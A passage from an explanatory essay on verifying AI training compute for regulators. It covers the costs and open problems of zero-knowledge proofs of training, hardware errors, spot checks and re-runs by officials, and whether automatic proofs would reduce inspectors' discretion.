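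Most of the saving comes from proving much less. In each table of numbers the auditor challenges, the proof covers 4,605 random entries. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10^-20. But the auditor challenges only some of the steps, and most challenges cover a single operation. In the paper's example of a 100,000-step run, only ten steps get a full proof. The auditor therefore gets a chance of catching a lie, as in covert security, but no proof that every step was correct. The challenges in the example cost about $326,000 in total, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget.

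The low overhead also depends on numbers that nobody has measured at scale. The largest source of overhead is making training exactly repeatable, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% on eight chips with a seven-billion-parameter model. They assume the fingerprints add 0.5% to 1.5%, but in their test program they added as much as 3.3%. With that figure, the total could reach 11.5%, which is above single digits. They also say that their assumed proving speed may be optimistic, and they describe the values in their summary of the design's targets as "not yet measured".

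The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, not mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both of which are now important at the frontier. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list these two gaps among thirteen open problems.

| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Proofs | (1) Find a shortcut for checking multiplications that involve rounding. (2) Make the proof of each multiplication smaller. (3) Prove the backward pass of a language model in the chips' own arithmetic. |
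| Repeatable training | (4) Make the attention calculation, which relates tokens to one another, repeatable with less than 5% overhead. (5) Adapt the proofs to chips from different makers. |
| Independent evidence | (6) Build an open, verified network device that is fast enough. (7) Match network traffic to the values in the model. (8) Observe traffic between chips inside a server. (9) Tell hardware errors from cheating. |
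| Other kinds of training | (10) Cover mixture-of-experts models. (11) Cover reinforcement learning. (12) Cover training across several data centres. |
| Software | (13) Convert ordinary training code into the specification that the proof uses. |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard problem 3 as the riskiest, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the method. Their first goal is a model with one million parameters, so the work is still far from handling a frontier model. Problem 8 involves a limit of today's trusted hardware, because Nvidia's protected mode has neither the interface nor the speed to continuously fingerprint the traffic between chips in a server.

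Problem 9 matters for any regulator that might punish a failed proof. Chips occasionally make undetected errors, and a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B might contain between 100 and 1,000 of them. An honest developer could fail a check because of one such error, so officials would have to investigate a failure before treating it as a violation.

A domestic regulator could use the useful parts of this design without the proofs. If a developer trained for more steps than it declared, the network devices would count more exchanges between servers than the declared steps require. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that comparing the two numbers needs no cryptographic proof. If the developer in the opening case had instead mixed 44% more data evenly into its declared steps, 13 random checks of the training data would have a 99% chance of catching the extra data. An official allowed to see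 the data can make these checks directly.

Once training is exactly repeatable, officials can also re-run a step themselves. At $2 per chip-hour, repeating one of 100,000 steps would cost about $560, while a full proof of that step would cost about $14,000. The developer would have to repeat the step anyway to make the proof, so the regulator would pay about 25 times as much for secrecy it does not need.

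### People who may not see the records

That secrecy is worth having when the verifier can't see the records, for example because export controls keep an American developer's logs from European officials. A hospital might also want evidence that only approved data was used to fine-tune its model. The hospital has no right to inspect the files of the company that did the fine-tuning, and it can punish a false statement only by suing.

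For many such audiences, a statement from the developer's own regulator would be enough. If an American authority had checked the logs, it could sign a short certificate for European officials with little extra work. Anyone who trusts the chip maker could rely on a TEE attestation, which would take less computation than a proof. The zero-knowledge proof is most useful to people who trust neither the regulator nor the chip maker, such as a rival government that distrusts both the American government and Nvidia. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues were considering international agreements of this kind, and they see dependence on a few chip makers as a weakness of trusted hardware.

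Members of the public could use proofs about the finished model sooner than proofs about its training. Liang and colleagues suggest that an auditor could choose a single text and have the developer prove how well the model predicts it, since an unusually good prediction can be a sign that the model memorised the text. Without seeing the model's weights, a novelist could use this to look for evidence that a developer trained on her book. But Duddu and colleagues warn that tests of whether a text was in the training data are unreliable for audits. Even if the proof showed that the developer had reported the result correctly, the novelist and the developer could still disagree about whether it meant the model was trained on her book.

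### Would cheap proofs replace officials?

If the thirteen problems can be solved and a proof costs the developer 3% of its training budget, the regulator could require a proof from every developer, and a computer could check them all in minutes. In the earlier example, the AI Office could examine only one developer in five, and the chance of punishment was 9.5%. If every developer had to submit a proof, one that had exceeded its declared limit would have to withhold the proof or submit an invalid one. If officials obtained a fine in half of these cases, as in that example, the chance of punishment would rise to about 50%.

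Automatic checks would also give officials less discretion. Officials could not go easy on a national champion or demand more evidence from a foreign company, and they would not learn training secrets that they could take to their next employer. Honest developers might get an answer within a day instead of waiting months for an inspector.

These advantages would matter for a routine claim that a model stayed below a threshold. But officials would have to translate the European Commission's counting rules, such as the exemption for failed experiments, into a specification of what the proof should count, and judge whether a developer had put work in the right category. They would make these judgments when writing the specification instead of during an inspection, which would make the judgments more consistent but mistakes harder to correct case by case.

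Discretion can also help officials find violations, as it did for the pollution inspectors in Gujarat. A regulator that accepted a valid proof and asked nothing further would miss any other irregularities in the logs. It would still need people to look for undeclared clusters and investigate failed proofs.

If proofs come to require little computation, a regulator could offer them as an alternative to routine sampling. A developer that submitted a valid proof of its compute would face fewer requests for logs, and officials could use the time saved to check developers that had not submitted one.
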